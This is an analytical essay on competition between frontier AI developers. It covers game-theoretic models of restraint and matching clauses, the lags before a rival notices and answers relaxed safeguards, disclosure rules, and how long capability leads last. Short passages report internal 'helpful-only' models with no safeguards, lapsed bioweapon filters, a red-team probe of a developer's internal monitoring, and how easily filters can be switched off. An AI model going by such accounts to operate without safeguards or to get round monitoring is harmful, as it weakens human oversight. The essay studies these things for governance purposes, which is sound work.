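The lasting lead has a large effect on both firms' earnings. At a disaster rate of 0.9 and a lag of 0.61, the first mover ends up 0.3 units of capability ahead. Until the race ends, it earns about 36 per cent more than it would if the two firms were level, and its rival earns about 46 per cent less. Restraint is still marginally worthwhile at these values because the race may not last long.

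### Stopping before the rival can tell

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would call for a pause if he could be sure all his competitors would join. Amodei agreed but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), released in July and revised in August, starts from this exchange.

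Here both firms are already racing, and each has to decide when to stop for good. Until both have stopped, disaster strikes at rate $\lambda$. A firm that has stopped keeps earning from the technology it has built, but a rival that continues erodes those earnings. The lag now delays news of restraint, so when a firm stops, its rival finds out after a random delay that averages $1/\omega$, where $\omega$ is the detection rate. Until then the rival cannot tell whether the firm is still racing, and even afterward it does not learn when the firm stopped.

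If the danger is great enough, each firm wants to stop provided that the other does. With instant detection this is easy to arrange, because a firm that stops knows that its rival will see it and follow. With slow detection, it stands still while its rival gains ground and the danger continues. Below a threshold $\bar\omega$, the cost of going first is so high that racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and in that equilibrium disaster is certain. (An equilibrium in which both stop still exists alongside it.) With the same kind of profit function as in the September model and a constant disaster rate above $\alpha$, the threshold is

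$$\bar\omega = \frac{r\alpha}{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}.$$

Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with $r = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, which gives a threshold of 1/15. The average delay can therefore be as long as 15 units of time, even though a race lasts only one unit on average before disaster strikes. At the threshold, a firm that stops first has a one-in-sixteen chance that its rival will notice before disaster strikes. It is still no worse off than if it had kept racing, because a joint stop is worth 10 per unit of current profit and a race that neither firm stops is worth only 1.18.

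Above the threshold, every equilibrium in this example ends the race in finite time. Each firm still prefers to stop second, so the firms may hold out for a while, but the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

### Why faster detection can first make things worse

So far, faster detection has only helped, but this changes once firms suspect that their rival may never stop, whatever they do. Fudenberg and Koh write $\ell$ for the odds that a rival is "rational", meaning willing to stop if stopping is in its interest. Odds of 0.09 correspond to a probability of about 8 per cent.

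Two firms that are willing to stop can end the race in two ways. They can both stop on an expected date, or one can stop first and hope that the other notices and follows. Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, since a willing rival will follow sooner. But it also makes it more attractive for a firm to break an expected joint stop and keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. The wait is short, and it protects the firm from stopping alone if its rival never stops.

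The table applies their formulas at odds of 0.09, with all values per unit of current profit. In every row, continuing to race is worth 1.18 against a rival that stops only after seeing the other firm stop.

| Detection rate $\omega$ | Average delay | Join an expected joint stop | Race on until there is proof | Stop first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | A joint stop is possible |
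| 1 | 1.0 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | Both race until disaster |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | Stopping first pays |

In the second row, firms do better to wait for proof than to stop together, but detection is still too slow for any firm to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh put the detection rate at which the joint stop fails at about 0.43, and the rate at which stopping first becomes worthwhile at about 1.79. Between these two rates, every equilibrium is an endless race.

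With these parameters, this reversal happens only if each firm puts the chance that the other is willing to stop at roughly 7 to 12 per cent. Less trusting firms cannot arrange a joint stop at any speed of detection for which the formulas hold. For more trusting firms, stopping first becomes worthwhile before the joint stop breaks down. Fast detection also guarantees little when trust is low, which may be a larger worry. At odds of 0.09 and a detection rate of 2, the bound that Fudenberg and Koh prove allows a probability of up to 90 per cent that two willing firms race forever. With instant detection, the bound is still 30 per cent.

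In the September model, by contrast, a shorter lag can only help. Both firms start out pacing, and the sooner one learns that the other has stopped, the sooner it punishes the other. Transparency becomes dangerous when firms that distrust each other are already racing and have to find a way out. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' protections once it has strong evidence that all of them are safe resembles the policy of continuing to race until there is proof. If every developer made that promise and none moved first, none would ever get the evidence.

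### How much depends on the assumptions

The September model rules out catching up once both firms race. If B could catch up with A as soon as it noticed A's move, the lead factor would disappear from $B(L)$. The critical lag would then be about 0.61 instead of 0.27 at a disaster rate of 0.75, and 1.06 instead of 0.61 at a rate of 0.9. The lasting lead therefore roughly halves the time available for a response. For a real rival that catches up gradually, the critical lag would fall between these values, but if being ahead also speeds up further progress, it would be even shorter than in the September model.

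The calculation for hidden models also starts from a tie. For unequal firms without a lag, Fudenberg and Koh study a pattern in which the firm behind always races until it catches up, and the leader, if the safety threshold is close enough, slows down and lets it catch up. Slowing down makes sense for the leader only if both firms pace once they are level. In one example, a leader that slows down and then faces a rival that keeps racing gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it never slows down. Under Anthropic's current policy, by contrast, the duty to delay ends when the lead does, which is when joint restraint would have to begin.

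A large gap can also undermine a deal between rivals. In Stafford and Trager's (2022) model of rival powers, a laggard can agree to give up one kind of technology in return for the leader's other discoveries, and its threat to resume the race gives the leader a reason to keep the deal. When the rewards for being ahead are high, this works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the idea that laggards race, as it attributes unsafe choices to falling behind. But its players faced private risks, so the experiment does not test whether the risk of a shared disaster would restrain them.

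Restraint probably gets harder with more than two firms. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of doom rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The July version of *Racing to Ruin* extends its result for instant detection to any number of firms, but its results for slow detection cover only two firms.

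The AGI model also includes an alternative to threats. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if a firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too. A matching clause weakens that effect because it lets the firm speed up again.

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the firms know the disaster rate and agree on it. If the true rate in the worked case is 0.9 but one firm believes it is 0.45, that firm will think mutual racing is better than mutual pacing, so no response, however fast, will deter it. A race model by RAND, an American research organisation, accordingly makes the decision to accelerate depend on perceived benefits and risks.

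Uncertainty can also make the rival reluctant to respond. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may rush to deploy to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. If A releases a model with weak safeguards and nobody knows how dangerous it is, B may prefer to wait and see what happens to A, which would be prudent but would lengthen the response lag.

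The September paper also makes matching look safer than it is by assuming that only the more capable firm's model creates danger, so that B's response adds none. If B's racing instead raised the disaster rate from 0.75 to 1, B would still gain by responding. The added risk would make a joint race worse for A, so the threat would deter better, and the critical lag would rise from 0.27 to about 0.41. OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk rules out this kind of response.

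Finally, only the prospect of disaster restrains firms in either model. They face no fines, lawsuits or angry customers, all of which would reduce the gain from relaxing safeguards and leave more time to respond. But disaster restrains firms only if it would end their own profits, so a catastrophe that killed thousands of people but left the industry in business would not deter them.

Even the risk of a disaster that ruins everyone may not deter firms from racing if the loser gets almost nothing anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which nearly the whole prize goes to the winner. In this model, a larger catastrophe widens the range of conditions under which firms deploy despite expecting to be worse off for it, rather than deterring them.

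## How long it takes to notice, decide and match

Fudenberg and Koh express the whole delay as a single number, a fixed lag in one model and a detection rate in the other. A real developer has to find out that a rival has relaxed its safeguards, confirm this and decide what to do, and then carry out the decision. Together, these three stages can take from about two weeks to well over a year, depending on what the rival did and what counts as a response.

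### Noticing the change

If a rival sells access to a model with weak filters, anyone with an account can find out by asking it for help the filters should block. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, list the ways outsiders learn about a released system, including user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and the scrutiny of competitors. A model that only the developer's staff use produces none of these signals.

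Internal models also tend to start with fewer safeguards. According to Kwon and Casper, companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research. Companies may also give internal models permissions that no customer would get, such as starting training runs. Outsiders therefore can't judge the safeguards on a company's internal models from its products.

The gap between internal use and release varies widely. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes. Anthropic staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, on 24 February, according to its *System Card* (2026). The company published the card 42 days later, on 7 April, and even then gave access only to a small group of partners. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal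 AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes weeks or months of internal use as normal.

Some models are never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and other work but that the company did not intend to release. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that insiders were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models. In earlier interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear answer on whether AI companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Half expected the companies to keep them internal,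 and only a fifth expected a public release.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap to grow. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) points out that a release requires filters, user interfaces, arrangements with cloud partners and legal work, all of which take effort away from internal research. Even if the gap stays the same length, it hides more when progress is faster. If a company's rate of progress doubles, a six-week gap contains as much progress as twelve weeks did before.

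A weakness in safeguards can stay hidden longer than a model can. Anthropic uses separate programs called classifiers to block exchanges in which its models might help someone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this on 14 August 2026, about 15 months after the lapse began and four months after it ended.

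Developers can be slow to notice their own problems. Members of Congress wrote in a letter to Anthropic that, by the company's own account, a cybersecurity incident in April 2026 went undetected for roughly three months. A competitor without access to the company's records would have been even less likely to spot it.

### Reporting deadlines

Outsiders who can't inspect a model depend on what its developer reports. The table lists the main reporting deadlines. SB 53 is California's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act is its New York counterpart, and the EU Code of Practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the EU's AI Act. The entries for these three follow Kwon and Casper's January 2026 account.

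| What the developer reports | Deadline | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Risk Report | Every 3 to 6 months, with a cut-off date up to 30 days before publication | The public, with redactions |
| Anthropic: analysis of an internal model with significantly greater risks | 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model could pose them | The public |
| OpenAI: material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework | 30 days after the change | The public |
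| SB 53 and RAISE Act: summary of risks from internal use | Quarterly | Authorities, in confidence |
| SB 53: safety incident | 15 days | Authorities |
| RAISE Act: safety incident | 72 hours | Authorities |
| EU Code: detailed Model Report | When the developer places the model on the market | Authorities |

The legal reporting deadlines do little to help a rival notice relaxed safeguards, because the developer reports to the authorities. The deadlines for incidents are short, but a decision to monitor less or to test for fewer days is not in itself an incident, so it would not trigger them. For models that stay inside the company, the main document under the EU Code is the developer's general safety framework. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, add that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what developers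 should make public about such models.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are more useful, since they have to cover noteworthy changes in its safeguards, but a change could still be seven months old before the public read about it. If Anthropic weakened an internal safeguard the day after one report's cut-off date, that report could appear 30 days after the cut-off without covering the change, and the next could appear up to six months later. The report of 14 August 2026 had a cut-off date of 15 July, so it used the full 30 days.

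The 30-day rule for riskier internal models is nominally faster, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic reaches its own conclusion about the model. The rule also applies only to models that pose significantly greater risks than those Anthropic has already analysed publicly, so a weaker safeguard on an otherwise familiar model might not qualify.

Changes to written policy become public much sooner. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy no later than the day it takes effect, and OpenAI allows itself 30 days for its Frontier Governance Framework. A developer that weakens its written policy would reveal it within about a month, while one that keeps its policy but applies it less strictly could go unnoticed for much longer.

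Redaction removes some of the details a rival would need most. Anthropic may cut technical details of its models and training methods, trade secrets, personal data, anything attackers could exploit, and anything it must keep confidential by law or contract. It promises to acknowledge each cut and aims to give a brief reason. These grounds are sensible, but a reader of the public version may learn that a safeguard has changed without learning how much faster the company can now train its models.

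Some of the evidence never appears in the report. METR, an independent evaluator, assessed part of Anthropic's February 2026 report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR received answers to more than two dozen questions, but a competitor could hardly expect the same. Williams and Freund also caution that Anthropic's reports still rest largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

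### Confirming and deciding

OpenAI's clause requires the company to confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed before adjusting anything. The time that outside experts get to test new models gives a rough idea of how long this might take. The blogger miclchen collected the published figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them. Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release and spent three weeks evaluating it. Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

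A short test may also be inconclusive. Apollo Research, another evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time.

All these testers had the developer's cooperation. Charnock and colleagues mention a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A rival would have to judge such systems from outside. For an unreleased model, rigorous confirmation could therefore take far longer than a few weeks, or be impossible. If it were impossible, a developer that kept to its own condition would never respond.

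OpenAI's other conditions add work but no fixed delay. A public acknowledgement takes little time to write. The company needs a new analysis to judge whether an adjustment would meaningfully increase the overall risk and whether its own safeguards would still be stronger than the rival's. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on safeguards and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and neither has a deadline. Treating a rival's model as part of the "baseline risk", which requires none of the four conditions, would probably be quicker.

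Anthropic has a longer procedure for decisions that rest mainly on marginal risk analysis. If it considers the industry-wide risk high, it must use its Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its judgement. It must also set out in the report the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, review the report before it goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust for approval.

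Anthropic sets no deadline for this approval, but its record suggests the board can act within weeks. Changes to the policy need the board's approval, in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic made four changes, 27 to 43 days apart, in the 134 days after version 3.0 took effect in February 2026. Most were minor, and a disputed decision to lower protections could well take longer.

Companies can react faster when they don't need formal approval. According to the letter from members of Congress, Anthropic began to review its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a failure similar to the one Anthropic had missed since April. The review was a step towards more caution, and only the start of an investigation, but it suggests that companies notice a rival's public admission almost immediately.

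A developer's use of an actual matching clause would be better evidence. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others with weak protections carry on, "has not yet arisen". However, its February 2026 rewrite of the policy comes close to using such a clause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by one of its employees, says that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might revise away key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. Anthropic then did revise them, and gave the collective action problem among developers as its reason. There is no lag to measure, because Anthropic was responding to the general state of the industry and not to a particular rival's action on a particular date.

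The rewrite also shows that a developer can avoid the conditions of its own matching clause by replacing the policy that contains them. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. Those companies could match Anthropic without having a matching clause, as soon as their boards approved a new text.

### Carrying out the response

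A developer can probably remove some safeguards within days. For example, it can turn off a filter without retraining the model, because the filter is a classifier that runs alongside it. Anthropic's contractors used its models for eleven months without the biological weapons classifiers. A developer may also not need to retrain a model to stop it refusing requests, since it may already have a helpful-only version. Anthropic had such a version of Mythos Preview, without any safeguards, during training.

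Tests are also easy to shorten, but this often saves little time. Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether Mythos Preview might damage its systems before allowing widespread internal use. A rival that skipped such a check would gain a day. Skipping outside testing would save between a few days and about four weeks, based on published test periods. Other developers can respond quickly to such cuts.

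It takes much longer to answer a rival that has used its freedom to develop a stronger model. The responding developer may have to take computing power away from customers or safety research, prepare a training run, complete it and refine the result. This would plausibly take months, depending on how many chips the developer has to spare and how far its plans have advanced. It can start at once if it has only been holding back a run that was ready, as OpenAI did with its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026, but the training still takes time.

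A developer that has waited for safety reasons can't get the lost time back by dropping the requirement that caused the delay. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to allow for more security. If a rival had skipped an equivalent delay, Anthropic could have abandoned its own security measures on finding out and still been behind.

Matching thus puts both developers under the same rules again, but it doesn't remove the lead that one gained before the other responded. Suppose that safety monitoring uses 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors, which is OpenAI's estimate for its own system. If developer A drops the monitoring, it can run 1.2 times as much AI research on the same chips. Assume, generously, that its progress speeds up by the same factor. After six months, A has made 7.2 months' worth of progress at the old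 pace, while B has made six months' worth.

B now drops its monitoring too. Both developers advance at the faster pace, and B needs one month to reach the point where A stood when B responded. This is B's catch-up time. By then A has moved on by another month, so it stays one month ahead. If relaxing multiplies the pace of progress by $s$ and the response lag is $L$, the catch-up time is

$$L\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right),$$

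or one sixth of the lag when $s = 1.2$. A two-week lag would leave B little more than two days behind. The lasting lead in Fudenberg and Koh's September model arises in the same way.

To catch up, B would have to advance faster than A for a while. It could do so by relaxing its safeguards further than A did, but OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival rules this out.

### Adding up the delay

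The next table combines the stages for two moves. In the fast case, a rival openly releases a model without filters, and the other developer responds by removing its own filters. In the slow case, a rival quietly drops internal safeguards to speed up its research, and the other developer responds with a stronger model.

| Step | Fast case | Slow case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change becomes visible | Same day | 7 months | Fast: assumed. Slow: documented, as the longest wait under Anthropic's reporting schedule |
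| Confirmation | 5 days | 4 weeks | Documented test periods, assumed to apply to a rival's system |
| Decision and approval | 1 week | 5 weeks | Assumed; the slow figure is typical of the time between Anthropic's policy revisions |
| Changing the rules | 1 day | 1 week | Assumed |
| Moving computing power and training a model | Not needed | 6 months | Assumed |
| Testing and announcing the model | Not needed | 6 weeks | Documented for Mythos Preview |
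| **Total** | **About 2 weeks** | **About 17 months** | |

In the slow case, the responding developer takes about nine months to match its rival's rules, and three quarters of that time goes into noticing the change. Turning the new rules into a model takes about eight more months, for a total of about 17. Neither total in the table is a hard limit. The gap in Anthropic's classifiers took 15 months to become public, and if the developer took that long to notice its rival's change, the slow total would rise to about 25 months.

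With the 5-3-1 payoffs and an effective discount rate of 100 per cent a year, the critical lag is 8.3 months. The fast response takes much less time than that, matching the rules in the slow case takes slightly longer, and a 17-month response is far too late. A developer that discounts the future at only 10 per cent a year would be deterred in every case, as long as it kept no advantage after the response.

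The first mover's gains also differ between the two cases. An open release without filters may attract customers, but rivals can see it and copy it quickly. Faster internal research adds to the first mover's lead every month that it stays hidden. The responding developer is therefore slowest to match in the case where delay sets it back most.

### Responding before there is proof

These totals assume that the responding developer waits until the rival's change is public. It might hear much earlier, because people talk to journalists and former colleagues, researchers move between companies, and large purchases of chips or electricity are hard to hide. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* also mentioned insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting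 about capabilities. A developer that expects its rivals to hear within weeks would expect a shorter head start than the seven months in the table.

This objection is serious for capabilities, since a breakthrough is exciting and many employees will know about it, but it is weaker for safeguards. Only a few people may be involved in a decision to monitor fewer internal models, and they are unlikely to boast about it. Job changes and chip orders can suggest that a company is speeding up, but they don't show whether it has dropped a safeguard to do so. A rumour would also not meet OpenAI's own requirement for rigorous confirmation, although a developer could start preparing a response while it looked for proof.

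Acting on weak signals is also risky. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company disclosed a large shift of computing power to internal use, its competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own AI research. Yet the company might not have relaxed any safeguard.

Such false alarms weaken deterrence, because they make restraint less rewarding. Let $q$ be the probability that B responds if A relaxes, and $f$ the probability that B "responds" although A has held back. Suppose that all responses are immediate and that A follows at once if B relaxes by mistake. On the 5-3-1 payoffs, A can then expect $5-4q$ if it relaxes and $3-2f$ if it holds back, so deterrence requires

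$$q > \frac{1+f}{2}.$$

Without false alarms, the threshold is 50 per cent, as before. If B would wrongly react to a restrained rival 20 per cent of the time, the threshold rises to 60 per cent, and if B would do so 40 per cent of the time, it rises to 70 per cent. If B is just as likely to respond whether or not A has relaxed its safeguards, the threat cannot deter A.

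## Whether a capability lead outlasts the response

A developer that relaxes its safeguards first and builds a better model may stay ahead even after its rival relaxes its own to match. How much this shortens the critical lag depends on how fast the lead fades.

### Adding a lead to the formula

Suppose that a response lag of $L$ years leaves the first mover with an advantage that adds $kL$ to its payoff rate at the moment of matching. The advantage then fades at rate $\delta$, so a share $e^{-\delta s}$ of it is left $s$ years later. With later payoffs discounted as before, this adds

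$$\int_L^\infty \rho e^{-\rho t}\,kL\,e^{-\delta(t-L)}\,dt = e^{-\rho L}\,\frac{kL\rho}{\rho+\delta}$$

to the first mover's average payoff. On the 5-3-1 payoffs, deterrence now requires

$$5\left(1-e^{-\rho L}\right)+e^{-\rho L}\left[1+\frac{kL\rho}{\rho+\delta}\right]\le 3.$$

The table gives the longest lag that meets this condition when $k = 4$. At that value, a three-month lag raises the first mover's payoff just after the match from 1 to 2. The value of $k$, like the payoffs, is invented for illustration. The average life of a lead is $1/\delta$.

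| Average life of the lead | $\delta$ | Critical lag, $\rho$ = 100% a year | Critical lag, $\rho$ = 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lead | – | 8.3 months | 6.9 years |
| 3 months | 4 | 6.9 months | 5.5 years |
| 7 months | 1.7 | 5.9 months | 4.3 years |
| Never fades | 0 | 3.8 months | 5.7 months |

For a developer that expects the contest to end soon, a permanent lead cuts the critical lag by a little over half. For a patient developer, it cuts the lag from almost seven years to less than six months, because that developer values every year it would hold the lead. Patience therefore makes deterrence easy when the first mover keeps no lead after the rival responds, but it hardly helps when the lead is permanent.

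The formula is crude for lags of several years, because in it the advantage grows in proportion to the lag without limit. But it shows what to look for in the evidence, which is whether leads shrink once rivals work under the same rules.

### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this comparison largely overlaps with one between American and Chinese models.

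Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the newest figures in *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how far open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking skills, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) measured how long open-weight developers took to beat particular closed models.

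| Published | Comparison | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Open-weight and closed, hacking | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | Open-weight and closed, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| August 2026 | Open-weight and two closed models from late 2025, software and research tasks | 4.8 and 6 months | Cloutier and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Open-weight and closed, hacking | 4–7 months | AISI |
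| May 2026 | Open-weight and closed, general | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and leading US models | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Data to December 2025 | Chinese and US models, general | 7 months on average since 2023, range 4–14 | Epoch AI |

The lowest figure, four months, depends heavily on how Epoch AI defined catching up. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in as few as 5 per cent of statistical resamples. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the gap rose to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year.

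Open-weight models also do better on tests that their developers can prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts these models' lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 is eight months behind is based on nine benchmarks, two of which the developer could not have seen.

Measuring a lead in months can also hide a sudden jump by the leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) recorded that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index in June 2026, level with a closed model only 3.4 months older. But the best closed model by then scored 60. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the large jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic and OpenAI achieved in April 2026. Conversely, a small percentage gap can hide a lag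 of several months. *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (Caixin Global, 2026) cited Stanford's AI Index for a gap of 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models, when estimates of the lag ranged from four to eight months.

These catch-up times don't show how quickly a lead shrinks, because the leader has usually advanced by the time the follower catches up. If the gap stays at seven months year after year, the lead isn't shrinking, however quickly the follower reproduces each model. Chinese developers are roughly in this position, according to Epoch AI's data. They narrowed a 14-month gap after May 2024, but no Chinese model has led the index since it began in 2023.

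There are some signs that followers are catching up faster. AISI measured a gap in hacking of six to ten months through most of 2025, and later estimated it at four to seven. Cloutier and colleagues argue that open-weight developers halve their catch-up time with each generation of technology. They took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers, and then 4.8 and 6 months to match the first dependable agents, an improvement smaller than a halving. But on the general index, the average gap between open-weight and closed models has grown slightly, from three months before October 2025 to four in 2026.

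### How often the leaders change places

The developers with matching clauses are mostly worried about each other, and they are much closer together in capability. In late May 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159.4 on Epoch AI's index, Google DeepMind's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1. At 14 points a year, the other three were between two and four months behind OpenAI. These gaps are uncertain, because Epoch's range for OpenAI's score is 155.8 to 167.5.

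First place changed hands at least six times between January 2025 and late May 2026, always between Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to Epoch's scores and release dates.

| New leader | Model | Date | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
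| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 70 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 14 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | Still ahead in late May, with a newer model |

The count treats a near-tie as no change, so it leaves out xAI's 0.16-point lead in July 2025, when Grok 4 scored just above o3. The count also depends on the version of the index. In an earlier version, GPT-5.2 scored two points less than Gemini 3 Pro, so OpenAI would not have regained first place in December.

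The last column depends on when companies released their models, so it doesn't measure how long a lead lasted. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 two weeks after Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it must have been well advanced with the model already. Two developers with equally good internal models would still swap first place in public whenever one of them released something, and releases have become more frequent. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic between them released a model every 51 days on average in the latest period, compared with every 120 days in the one before. The table does show that no company has pulled steadily away from the others, as a company with a permanent and growing lead could have done.

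### Why leads fade

Ideas spread even when their inventors keep the details to themselves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers had their own within months, some with several times less computing power. Knowing that an approach works helps a great deal, because a developer can then concentrate on it. Researchers also gossip, and they take what they know with them when they change employers.

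A leader can also read its followers' papers and hire their staff, and the richest companies can pay the most. Epoch therefore doubts that copying alone can make up for a large difference in computing power. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A follower that learned everything about a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep developing its models during that time.

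Copying closes more of the gap between companies of similar size. If A is ahead only because it found a better method, and B has as many chips, B catches up once it has learned the method and trained a model with it. If A's lead comes from a larger training run, B can also buy or rent more computing power. American export controls on advanced chips limit Chinese developers' ability to do this, which may be why first place moves back and forth between OpenAI and Google while the gap between the United States and China persists.

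Followers can also learn directly from the leader's model by distillation, which means putting many questions to a stronger model and training their own on its answers. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes one case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve an Alibaba model.

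Epoch judges from patchy evidence that distillation could plausibly reduce the computing power a follower needs several-fold. It works less well for small models. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model, which scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition, into smaller ones. A version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9. Followers also still need large-scale training by trial and error to develop broad reasoning skills, and a developer that learns only from its rival's answers will have trouble overtaking it. The Shanghai researchers cautioned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

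### The dispute over distillation

If rivals catch up mostly through distillation, leads could last much longer once developers learn to block it. Three American agencies believe that they do. NSA, CISA and FBI's September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of having extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and write that it gives them "significantly shorter AI development timelines". Anthropic had made similar accusations in February. According to Just Security, Anthropic said that three of the companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models.

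The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until late September 2025, eight months after the first version of R1. This discrepancy makes the advisory a poor guide to how much distillation contributed to any one model, though it doesn't refute the accusation.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. A spokesperson described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. Sources in the November Reuters review did not dispute that distillation occurs, but they disagreed about its importance. An American official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese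 models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Epoch's rough numbers are consistent with both accounts. If distillation lets a follower match the leader with a quarter of the computing power, a company with a tenth of the leader's resources still has to make up a factor of 2.5 by other means or lag behind. Distillation would then be the largest single contribution, but far from the whole explanation.

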